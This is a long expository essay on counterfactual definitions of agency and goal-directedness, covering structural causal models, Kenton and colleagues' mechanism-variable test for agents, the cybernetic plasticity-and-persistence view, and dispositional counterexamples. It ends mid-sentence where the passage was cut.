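# Defining agency, goals and responsibility through counterfactual dependence

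## What it means for behaviour to depend on its outcome

Counterfactual accounts of agency identify an agent by how it would behave if circumstances were different, especially if its actions had different effects. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been otherwise, such as "if the road had been dry, the car would have stopped". Philosophers have long used counterfactuals to analyse causation, and some philosophers and computer scientists now also use them to define goals, intentions, blame and moral responsibility. These definitions are attractive largely because one can ask what a company, a bacterium or a computer program would do under changed conditions without first settling whether it thinks or feels.

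*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with two examples. A firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit, and a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. An observer who recorded only the outcomes could call both optimal. But if customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe got wider. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the firm is an agent and the rock is not. They wanted a test that would find the agents in machine-learning systems, where researchers often just assume which part is making the decisions.

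Describing the firm as pursuing profit does not distinguish it from the rock, because the rock can also be described as having a goal, such as blocking a pipe, which it always achieves. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the general point that every system with outputs can be understood as if it had a goal. The firm and the rock differ in what would happen under other conditions, so a record from a single unchanging set-up cannot distinguish them, however long it runs.

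### A model with two variables

The usual tool for working out such counterfactuals is the structural causal model, a set of variables and equations in which each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest, which are called endogenous. To represent chance, the modeller assigns probabilities to the exogenous variables, and the equations then determine the probabilities of the endogenous ones.

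The firm needs only two endogenous variables, its price P and its profit U. Suppose that each unit costs £2 to make, that the firm can charge either £4 or £6, and that the number of buyers is 20 − sP, where s is an exogenous variable for how strongly buyers react to price. (The numbers are purely illustrative.) Profit is then the margin on each unit times the number of buyers:

U = (P − 2)(20 − sP)

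In a relaxed market s is 2, and the firm makes £32 by charging £6 or £24 by charging £4. In a tight market s is 3, and the same prices bring in £8 and £16. Profit also serves here as the firm's utility function, meaning the numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent supposedly maximises. Since the firm has to choose a price before it knows what the market will be like, the best it can do is maximise expected utility, the average of U weighted by the probability of each case. If the market is relaxed with probability q:

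Expected profit at £6 = 32q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 24q

Expected profit at £4 = 24q + 16(1 − q) = 16 + 8q

The two expected profits are equal when q is one half. When q is higher, the firm does better to charge £6, and when q is lower, £4. At q = 0.8, for instance, the expected profit is £27.20 if the firm charges £6 and £22.40 if it charges £4. At q = 0.2, the figures are £12.80 and £17.60.

The equation for P is the firm's policy. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for how a system's action depends on what it observes. This firm observes nothing about s before it acts, so its policy is a single price. A firm with good market research could adopt the policy "£6 if the market is relaxed, £4 if it is tight", which would raise its expected profit to £28.80 at q = 0.8.

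An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its equation, from outside the model. Suppose q is 0.8 and a regulator orders the firm to charge £4. We represent the order by replacing the firm's policy with P = 4 and leaving the profit equation alone. Expected profit falls to £22.40. The chance of a tight market stays the same, because the replacement changes nothing upstream of the price. The firm would normally charge £4 only if it expected a tight market, but inferring from the ordered price that a tight market was likely would wrongly put expected profit at £17.60. The philosopher David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory of causation dates from 1973, called this kind of reasoning "backtracking" and excluded it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis held the past fixed up to about the moment of the supposed change, which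 has much the same effect as replacing an equation.

Defining agency in terms of interventions would be circular if every intervention had to be made by an agent, such as the regulator. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, with "no essential connection with human action". A printing error that put £4 on every label would serve as an intervention just as well.

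### Three questions about the firm and the rock

The statement "the behaviour depends on the outcome" can conflate at least three claims.

An outcome is robust if it would still come about when something disturbed the system. The firm's outcome is fairly robust. If a clerk labels the stock at £4 by mistake, somebody will eventually notice and put the price back up. How robust the rock's blockage is depends on the current. In slow water, one kick dislodges the rock and the pipe runs freely from then on. In a fast current, the water may carry the same rock back into the mouth of the pipe every time someone pulls it out. The blockage is then very robust, but this does not make the rock any more like the firm.

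The rock still lacks sensitivity to consequences, meaning that its behaviour would not change if the effects of that behaviour changed. If q fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and the firm knew, it would cut its price. But if the pipe were widened so that the rock no longer stopped the water, the current would still carry the rock to the same place. Kenton and colleagues base their definition on this sensitivity. The formal version needs additional variables, called mechanism variables, which represent how each ordinary variable responds to its causes.

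The condition "let the firm know" matters because the firm can respond only to changes it learns about before setting its price. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions that come before an agent has chosen its policy, to which it can adapt, from interventions that come afterwards, to which it cannot. Suppose the firm has already printed a year's catalogues at £6 when the market tightens. Its expected profit is £12.80, when it could have been £17.60. For that year its profits are not robust at all, yet the firm is as sensitive to consequences as before, since it would have printed a different price had it known. Sensitivity can therefore exist without robustness, the reverse of the case of the rock in the fast current.

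A separate test is whether a system makes a difference to the outcome, meaning that the outcome would have been different, or less likely, had the system acted otherwise. The firm passes this test because, in the model, charging £4 at q = 0.8 would have cost it £4.80 in expected profit. The rock also passes, if we loosely count its position as an action, because the water would have flowed had the rock been lying somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses an example in which Suzy throws a stone and a window breaks. Let S be 1 if she throws and W be 1 if the window breaks, and the simplest equation is W = S. This correctly implies that the window would not have broken if she had not thrown. The equation doesn't represent whether she was aiming at the window, and it would be the same if a gust of wind had thrown the stone.

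In an essay on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues draw a similar distinction using the example of Mr Jones and his sprinkler. Mr Jones's decision to turn the sprinkler on affects how green his grass is, which they call influence. He probably wouldn't water the grass if it didn't need water, which they call adaptation. They consider both to be ingredients of agency, with adaptation the most important.

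Definitions of goals and agency draw mainly on robustness and sensitivity, but differ on which matters more. Definitions of responsibility start from difference-making, because it is odd to hold someone responsible for something that would have happened whatever they did. Difference-making is not enough for responsibility, though, since the rock made a difference to the water and nobody blames it.

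### Causes, behaviour and consciousness

Definitions like these are mechanistic in that they refer to causes and behaviour but not to feelings. We can test the firm for sensitivity by working out what it would charge in various markets, without knowing whether being a firm feels like anything. For this reason, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which uses the definition from Kenton and colleagues, calls it functional as opposed to phenomenal.

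"Mechanistic" also has a stricter meaning that doesn't fit a model like the one above. Philosophers of science often use the word for explanations in terms of a thing's working parts, whereas the model records only what makes a difference to what. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that Kenton and colleagues model agents from the outside, and that predicting a system's behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that initiates it. This seems right as a description, but it is less clear that it counts against the definition, since a thermometer can identify a fever without explaining it.

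Leaving out feelings is not quite the same as leaving out consciousness, because the word has more than one sense. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state, such as being in pain or hearing a sound. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples. Access consciousness is the availability of information. A state has it if its content is "poised" for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not treat speech as essential, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access consciousness.

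In blindsight, some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they are reliably right. They cannot use the information without being made to guess. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who can. The knowledge that there is a horizontal line pops into this person's head unprompted and ready to use, with no visual experience of the line. The perceptual state behind that knowledge would be access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. Block claims only that such a case is conceivable, not that any such patient exists, and this is enough to show that the two concepts are different.

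Access consciousness fits a counterfactual approach well. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads Block's "poised" as "disposed", and a disposition is largely about what a thing would do in the right conditions. One could look for access consciousness by changing the information a system receives and checking whether its reasoning and actions change to match. Phenomenal consciousness is much harder to fit in. Block holds that it is distinct from any cognitive or functional property, though he calls this claim controversial. If he is right, no set of facts about what a system would do constitutes experience. A firm can use its sales figures for planning and reporting, which looks a lot like access, but few people would infer that the firm has experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether moral responsibility requires phenomenal consciousness.

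### The standard theory of action

Most philosophers of action start from the agent's mind. In the view that grew out of work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and intentional action is closely tied to acting for reasons. Anscombe thought the link between a reason and an action was logical and so could not be causal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Davidson argued against her that a person may have several reasons for doing something but act on only one, and that this is the reason that plays a causal role in the action. His view largely prevailed. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A shopkeeper who raises her price because she wants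 more profit, and believes a higher price will bring it, easily meets this condition.

The phrase "in the right way" is hard to explain. Davidson described a climber who intends to let go of the rope holding another man, to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so that his grip loosens. His mental states caused the movement, but he did not perform an action. A simple counterfactual test may not rule out this case either. If the climber had known that loosening his grip would not free him of the weight, he would presumably not have formed the intention, would not have lost his nerve, and would have kept hold of the rope. His movement therefore depends on its expected effects. A defender of the counterfactual approach would have to require more, perhaps that the movement adjust to a range of changes, such as whether a quick or a slow release would work.

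The two approaches also differ on what can be an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that agents are "moved by reasons", a phrase they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but they put "expects" and "knew" in quotation marks and use adaptation in place of belief. Most defenders of the standard theory require internal states that represent the world and the agent's aims. By that standard, it is doubtful whether bacteria and many machines are agents, however well they adapt. The standard theory does not require the agent to be conscious of those states at the time. Davidson's example was a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. Davidson thought it was enough that the cook would have reasoned from that desire to that action if he had been aware of his attitudes, which is itself a counterfactual condition. Some philosophers who follow Kant reject both starting points. According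 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, they think the study of action has to begin from the agent's perspective rather than with causal explanations from an objective standpoint.

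## Goals as outcomes a system keeps reaching when disturbed

The cybernetic view defines a goal as an outcome that a system keeps reaching from different starting points and in spite of disturbances. The standard theory of action starts from beliefs and desires, but the machines that engineers were building in the 1940s had neither. A heat-seeking missile still turned when its target turned, much as a falcon does when it chases a pigeon. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to say what such machines and animals have in common by looking at their patterns of behaviour. G. Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the idea over the next two decades. The view is named after cybernetics, the science of control that Wiener founded, and philosophers also use Nagel's name for it, the system-property view.

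The cybernetic view removes the old puzzle of how a future event could cause a present one. A falcon dives for the sake of a catch that has not happened yet, but on this view present causes are enough to explain the dive. The falcon sees where the pigeon is, turns towards it, and looks again. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow associated purpose with loops of this kind, particularly negative feedback, in which the effects of a system's output return as input and restrain the output. In a thermostat, heat from the boiler eventually reaches the sensor that switches the boiler off. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, rejects the view but grants that, if sound, it would unify very different cases without appealing to future causes or treating machines as people.

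On this view, a system's goal depends on how the system works now, not on its history. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, points out that a device that came about by accident could still have a goal in this sense, which theories that ground goals in history would deny. The designer's intention does not determine the goal either. Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950 that a weapon might home in on innocent people although its designer did not intend this. Defining the weapon's goal by the designer's intention would also explain one purpose by another, and the cyberneticists wanted to explain purposes in terms of something else.

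### Plasticity and persistence

This account of goals relies mainly on two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent with respect to the outcome if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and stays on course. A disturbance is anything, inside or outside the system, that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

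A falcon hunting over a field has both properties. Its behaviour is plastic because it makes its way towards nearby prey wherever it starts, and persistent because it changes its flight if the prey runs or a tree stands in the way. The human body regulates its temperature in the same way, although the outcome is a state to maintain rather than a target to approach. This regulation is plastic because it keeps the body at about 37°C in both warm and cold rooms, and persistent because the body shivers to make up the lost heat when the air suddenly turns colder.

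Nagel's favourite example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks a lot, its kidneys take water out of the blood faster. If it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. Nagel also used persistence to exclude cases such as the knee-jerk reflex. The biologist Ernst Mayr had linked goal-directedness to control by a program, such as the one in an organism's DNA. Nagel objected that a program could control the knee-jerk reflex too, but that the reflex lacks persistence because it doesn't produce the kick in another way if someone holds the leg down.

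Neither definition contains the word "goal" or an equivalent, which is the main attraction for a reductionist, someone who wants to explain goals entirely in other terms. An observer can also test for both properties by moving the system or getting in its way. Functions might then follow from goals. Nagel thought that an item's function is what it contributes to a goal of the larger system. On this view, a function of shivering is to help keep the body at 37°C.

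The definition of a disturbance already contains a counterfactual, because it refers to what would have happened without compensation. Sommerhoff went further in *Analytical Biology* (1950) and, according to Tugby, defined both adaptation and what he called directive correlation in counterfactual terms. Roughly, directive correlation means that what a system does matches what its surroundings do, and would still have matched if the surroundings had been different.

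### Optimising systems

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* develops a very similar idea in computer science. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when perturbed along the way. Moving towards the targets from anywhere in the basin corresponds to plasticity, and recovering from perturbations corresponds to persistence.

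One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by looking for the lowest point of the function (x² − 2)². It begins with an estimate of 1, where the slope is −4. The program multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate, which gives 1.004, and repeats this until it reaches 1.41421. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still reaches 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable.

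Flint's claim that this works for any number the computer can represent is not quite right. If the new estimate is −1, the program settles on −1.414. At 0, the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately, and at 100, the steps are so large that the estimate diverges. The example still illustrates the point, and Flint agrees that every basin of attraction has an edge.

The definition also covers systems with many parts, such as a group of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. The definition excludes billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else if one of them is nudged, and a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. A capped bottle keeps water in, but it doesn't count either, because nothing brings back a water molecule that gets outside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

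### The ball in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is a problem for all these definitions. It rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after every push, so its behaviour is both plastic and persistent. Yet hardly anyone would say that the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom. Nagel admitted that plasticity and persistence apply to "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium.

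Borrowing from Sommerhoff, he replied that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent. Within limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. A simple pendulum seems to fail this condition. If the wind pushes a bob of mass m to an angle θ, the laws of mechanics and the displacement together fix the restoring force at mg sin θ. In a mammal, by contrast, no law of nature on its own connects the speed at which the kidneys remove water with the speed at which the muscles release it.

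Nagel did not specify clearly which variables must be independent, and Bedau tries six readings. The loosest requires only that two independent variables govern the system. A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the air temperature changes the length of the band and cannot be worked out from gravity. A pendulum hanging from a balloon also passes, because the pull of gravity on it changes as the balloon rises and falls.

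A stricter reading requires two restoring forces, or compensating variables, that are independent of each other. This excludes both of those pendulums and keeps the mammal with its kidneys and muscles. However, a steel bob swinging above a magnet also has two independent restoring forces, gravity and magnetism, and adding a magnet to a pendulum does not give it a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the mammal, because its kidneys and muscles each respond only to the concentration of water in the blood, not to each other.

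Another option is to require the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones, but this would exclude healthy kidneys, because kidneys are healthy when their activity matches the disturbance. In 1977 Nagel therefore made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls how much steam enters an engine. If an engineer unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so their usual match comes from how the machine is built and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble in the bowl, because nothing pushes the marble back if someone shatters the bowl.

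The last reading requires that the connection between disturbance and correction not be too simple or direct. Bedau responds with the example of a pendulum that hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is now very indirect, but the device is still a pendulum and so still not goal-directed.

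Nagel's reply therefore does not exclude every system that merely settles into an equilibrium. The exception for construction comes closest to doing so, but bowls have a construction just as steam engines do. Bedau's objections rely on the intuition that no pendulum, however elaborate, has a goal, and someone who doubted this could resist them.

Bedau himself argues that the marble's rolling is not goal-directed because it has no value for anyone. If an animal had an organ of balance made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, the same motion would benefit the animal and would be part of a goal-directed system. He treats benefit only as a necessary condition, and he allows that an intended benefit might be enough to meet it. The weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined is a difficult case for this view. When it chases innocent people, nobody benefits and nobody intended the chase,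 but it is hard to deny that it is chasing them.

Nagel was unsure whether goal-directed systems could be sharply distinguished from others. Patrick Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book that leaves open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. Before Newton, people regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed that everything had its natural place. Independence was also relative to the laws of nature known at the time, and Nagel accepted that a discovery in physics could therefore change whether a system counted as goal-directed.

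Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, though a weak one, because it returns to the bottom after a push but can't get past a barrier across the slope. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint treats the two cases as points on a continuous scale of robustness.

They also differ in what Flint calls retargetability. Someone could make the robot carry the ball to the top of the valley instead by changing a few cells of its memory, but no microscopic change to the ball and the valley alone would have that effect. Flint suggests that retargetability may bring us closer to the concept of an agent. He treats goal-directed agents as only a small part of the class of optimising systems, which also includes things that are not agents, such as trees.

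Counting the ball as goal-directed is consistent, but the resulting concept is much wider than goal-directedness. Nagel refused to count it because he thought a concept of goal-directedness that covered nearly every process would be superfluous. Bedau adds that the account is wrong about broken systems. A faulty thermostat that keeps a room at 30°C when the dial is set to 20°C is plastic and persistent with respect to 30°C, so on this account 30°C would be its goal.

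### Goals that are never reached

A faulty thermostat still settles at some temperature, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described machines that overshoot their target again and again and never recover. Lowell Nissen later objected that theories like Braithwaite's are "trial and success" theories, since they ascribe a goal to a kind of system only after people have seen such systems reach it. Such theories leave out much behaviour that plainly has a goal but never achieves it.

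In 1963, Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. If we drop the requirement that the cat succeed, its behaviour no longer determines what it is after, because crouching is as consistent with hunting a bird as with hunting a mouse. If having a goal just means displaying a certain pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits both goals equally well, then nothing makes it true that the cat is after a mouse, which is a deeper problem than a shortage of evidence.

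Flint's definition has a similar difficulty. It applies to closed systems, and a closed room containing a cat, a hole and no mouse does not tend towards a configuration in which the cat has caught a mouse. That tendency would appear only if someone put a mouse in.

Some cybernetic theorists, including Adams and Faber, proposed that a goal-directed system contains an internal representation of its goal, which determines what the goal is even if the system never achieves it. This account works reasonably well for the cat. But the theory was also supposed to cover thermostats, and, as Tugby objects, it is hard to see how something so simple could literally represent anything.

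The other option is to consider what the cat would do if things were different, as Andrew Woodfield suggested in 1976. The simplest version, which Tugby spells out, is this:

A cat's crouching by a hole has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out, adjusting its behaviour as necessary.

The cat can satisfy this condition without ever seeing a mouse, and the condition's right-hand side contains no reference to goals or intentions. It also only slightly extends Nagel's account, which already described the regulation of water in the blood partly in terms of what the kidneys would have done under other conditions. Tugby agrees that this is probably the reductionist's best option, but thinks it faces problems almost immediately.

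### Finks, antidotes and mimickers

Philosophers have tried to analyze dispositions, such as fragility and solubility, in the same way. On a simple account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Tugby argues that the standard counterexamples to such accounts also apply to goals, and that critics of the cybernetic view had found several of them years earlier without noticing the connection.

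In 1994, C. B. Martin introduced the "fink", a machine that would cut the power to a live wire at the instant a conductor touched it. The wire is live until then, even though no current would flow into the conductor. This is a counterexample to the view that a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. In Tugby's version for goals, a cat is hunting mice, but its owner would produce salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it was never hunting mice. Nissen had described a similar case in 1981, in which a person wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how intimidating the lock was.

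In 1997, David Lewis proposed a repair to the analysis of dispositions. A fink works by changing some intrinsic property of the thing, so Lewis's analysis asks what would happen if the thing kept that property long enough to respond. Applied to the cat, the repair requires that it would catch a mouse if one appeared and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties until the chase was over. This handles the salmon case, because a cat that lost interest in the mouse would not have kept those properties. Listing "wanting the mouse" among them would be circular, but a reductionist could follow Lewis in requiring only that there be some intrinsic property which, together with the stimulus, would cause the response, without naming that property.

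An antidote defeats this repair because it blocks a disposition's effect without changing the object's intrinsic properties. In Alexander Bird's example, a pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction above a certain mass. Boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, but they don't change the uranium. Tugby adapts a case from Douglas Ehring in which a bird of prey systematically misses its mark, wounding its prey instead of killing it. If this happens because the prey in that region cast strange shadows that disorientate the bird, the bird keeps all the properties that make it a hunter but would not kill the prey. The repaired analysis then implies that killing was not its goal.

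A mimicker causes the opposite error, making the analysis ascribe a property that is absent. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck. A man who hates the noise would tear the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck. Scheffler had in effect found a mimicker for his cat at the mousehole. If a bowl of cream appeared within range, the cat would go after it and get around obstacles to reach it. The reasoning that gave the cat the goal of catching a mouse therefore implies that it also has the goal of getting cream. Ehring's bird can also serve as an example, because it behaves exactly as though it wanted to wound its prey.

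### No obstacles, or enough cases

Woodfield had seen that any counterfactual analysis would need to rule out interference. He did not hold the cybernetic view, but he considered a clause on Braithwaite's behalf, which said that the behaviour would have reached the goal if there had been no obstacles. He counted the absence of something essential as an obstacle, so the clause covers the case of the missing mouse.

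It is hard to define an obstacle. Nobody could write a complete list, because it would have to include salmon, shadows, intimidating locks and indefinitely many other things. If an obstacle is whatever would prevent the outcome, the clause means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something happened such that it did not. That is equally true of the doormat and everything else, so the condition does not tell us which things have goals.

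David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested in 2008 that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. For the cat, these cases are the many ways a mouse might come out of the hole, and the test is whether the cat would catch it in enough of them. An owner with salmon is present in only a few, so one fink no longer matters. The account also lets dispositions come in degrees, which suits goals well. Tugby calls it one of the more promising recent proposals, but notes that Barbara Vetter has raised a triviality worry about it too.

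Choosing the proportion is harder for goals than for fragility, because hunters often fail. Suppose a cat would catch three in ten mice, and its pounce would wake the dog nine times in ten. Any threshold low enough to count catching the mouse as a goal also counts waking the dog. Persistence distinguishes the two, since the cat would change direction to follow the mouse but would do nothing extra to wake the dog. Persistence does not help with Ehring's bird, which wounds its prey in most cases and adjusts its flight every time, so a count of cases implies that it is trying to wound.

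### Goal-directedness as a power

After failures of this sort, Martin, George Molnar, Stephen Mumford and others stopped trying to analyse dispositions and accepted them as real, irreducible features of things, which they call powers. On their view, a glass would break if struck because it is fragile, not the other way round. The counterfactual is evidence of fragility, but it can be false of a fragile glass or true of one that isn't fragile.

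Tugby explores the same approach to goals. Goal-directedness would be a power of a complex system, one that can operate from many starting points and despite disturbances. Plasticity and persistence remain in the account, but they describe the power instead of replacing it. The cat at the mousehole has a power aimed at catching mice, whether or not a mouse comes. Salmon would remove that power, shadows can block it without removing it, and cream would activate a different one.

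Supporters disagree about what it means for a power to aim at something. Molnar compared it to the way a thought can be about a thing that does not exist, Bird treats it as a relation between properties, and Nick Kroll treats being directed at an end as basic. Plasticity does not settle whether they or the reductionists are right. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* uses Braithwaite's 1947 concept of plasticity to define a kind of teleology that most physicalists would reject.

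Tugby does not claim to have shown that a counterfactual analysis is impossible, and the powers view has its own difficulties. He acknowledges the problem of impossible goals. Someone may spend years trying to square the circle with a ruler and compass, which cannot be done, so it is odd to say that he has a power to do it. Tugby also leaves open how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as goal-directed. If the threshold is low, most or all powers will qualify, presumably including the marble's power to return to the bottom of the bowl.

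A reductionist can answer that the power explains little. On this view, the cat behaves as it does because of its eyes, muscles and nervous system, and anyone who fully understood how these work could already predict what it would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby accepts that lower-level powers may ground a goal-directed power, but denies that the goal-directed power therefore reduces to them. He and the reductionist disagree about whether anything remains to be explained once the mechanism is known, and observing the cat's behaviour cannot settle that.

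The "no obstacles" clause need not be trivial either. Persistence always means persistence within some range of disturbances, and an investigator can specify that range in advance. For example, the mice might have to be a certain size and leave the hole at a certain speed, with no other food in the room. The claim that the cat would catch them could then turn out to be false. However, this means that a system has a goal only relative to a range that someone has chosen. A critic can also object that the investigator rules out other food only because they already know it would change the cat's goal.

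Scheffler's objection about the cream works against an analysis based on what the cat would do if something appeared. The reductionist can answer it better by asking what the cat's crouching depends on. The cat would presumably leave the hole if it learned that the mice had gone for good, but it would stay if it learned that there was no cream in the house. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this kind of dependence. Finks are still a problem, however, because the cat might stay for a warm cushion if someone put one beside the hole just as the cat learned that the mice had gone.

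## Agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had other effects

Philosophers were asking what a cat's crouching depends on long before Kenton and colleagues. Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), held that behaviour is goal-directed when it occurs because the goal requires it. Larry Wright modified this, since there is usually more than one way to catch a mouse and so no single way is required. On the analysis in his book *Teleological explanations* (1976), an animal does B for the sake of G if and only if:

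1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second condition excludes the marble in the bowl. Rolling downhill tends to take the marble to the bottom, but that result is not why it rolls. If someone cut a hole in the bottom, the marble would still roll down and fall out. By contrast, a cat that has learned to wait at mouseholes waits there because it tends to catch mice that way.

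Wright called his analysis etiological, meaning that it is about the causes of behaviour. The cat crouches because crouching tends to lead to catching mice, and that tendency already exists, so a future event does not have to cause a present one. The worry about backwards causation also assumes that the future event happens, but Tugby points out in *Teleology* that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything.

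It is less obvious how a tendency can cause anything, but one answer is learning. A rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called behaviour shaped by its past consequences "operant", and claimed that it is "essentially the field of purpose". Ringen (1976) argues that Taylor's analysis gives this claim limited support.

Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objects that Wright's analysis does not remove the threat of reverse causation for animals, and that it is wrong about intentional human action. If a woman presses the button of a lift that is out of order, she cannot be pressing it because that tends to bring the lift, since it doesn't. Wright could reply that pressing lift buttons generally brings lifts. But it seems more relevant that she would take the stairs if she found out it was broken.

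Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Their paper, whose journal version followed in 2023, also gives a procedure for finding agents by experiment. The procedure is meant to identify which part of a system is the agent, which Flint's definition of an optimising system does not specify.

### Variables for how things work

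An ordinary structural causal model cannot express the definition. In the model of the firm, one equation gives the profit at each price and another gives the price, but the model does not represent how the second equation would change if the first did.

Kenton and colleagues therefore add one mechanism variable for each ordinary, or "object-level", variable. The mechanism variable determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the firm's price is its pricing policy, and the one for its profit is the way profit depends on price, including how strongly buyers react. Mechanism variables can influence one another, even in a loop, as when two firms each choose a policy based on the other's.

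Arrows between mechanisms violate the common assumption in causal machine learning that mechanisms are independent. In the standard example of independence, altitude affects temperature through the same physical law everywhere, even though some countries are higher than others. A pricing policy, by contrast, changes when buyers change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an agent's policy violates the assumption and that sociological data probably do too.

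Interventions that an agent can adapt to are mechanism interventions, because they change a mechanism variable. An example is a change in the market before a firm prints its catalogues. Interventions that come too late for the agent to adapt to are ordinary interventions, which set an object-level variable.

### The mouse on the ice

The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

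A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left:

Chance of cheese if it chooses right = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Chance of cheese if it chooses left = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

If the experimenters change q to 0.1, these numbers swap and the mouse does better to go left. Changing the ice so that p = 0.25 has the same effect, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side it did not choose and should aim away from the cheese.

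| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Chance if right | Chance if left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In general, choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are both above one half or both below it. Here p and q are the values of the mechanism variables for position and cheese, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism variable for its choice. Since changing either p or q can change the policy, the model has an arrow from each of them to the policy.

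An experimenter who tried only small changes could easily miss these arrows. If q falls only to 0.6, going right still gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.55, so its policy stays the same. The experimenter might then mistake the mouse for a clockwork toy that always turns right.

In a mechanism intervention on the cheese, the experimenters put the cheese on the left in nine trials out of ten from then on and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle. An ordinary intervention affects only one trial. For example, at q = 0.9, someone might lift the mouse into the left-hand square after it has set off to the right. The mouse then has a 0.1 chance of cheese on that trial, but it could not have chosen differently, because it learns only from earlier trials.

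Adaptation also comes in degrees. A mouse that kept going right at q = 0.1 would get the cheese with probability 0.30 instead of the 0.70 it could have had. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how well an agent adapts by this kind of shortfall, called regret. They would also measure how quickly it adapts, and to which changes.

### Telling ends from means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse presumably cares about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues test for this by using mechanism interventions to cut variables off from their effects, so that the mouse can learn that the connection is gone.

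Suppose that there is an arrow from the mechanism of some outcome to the mechanism of some behaviour. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow terminal if it meets two conditions:

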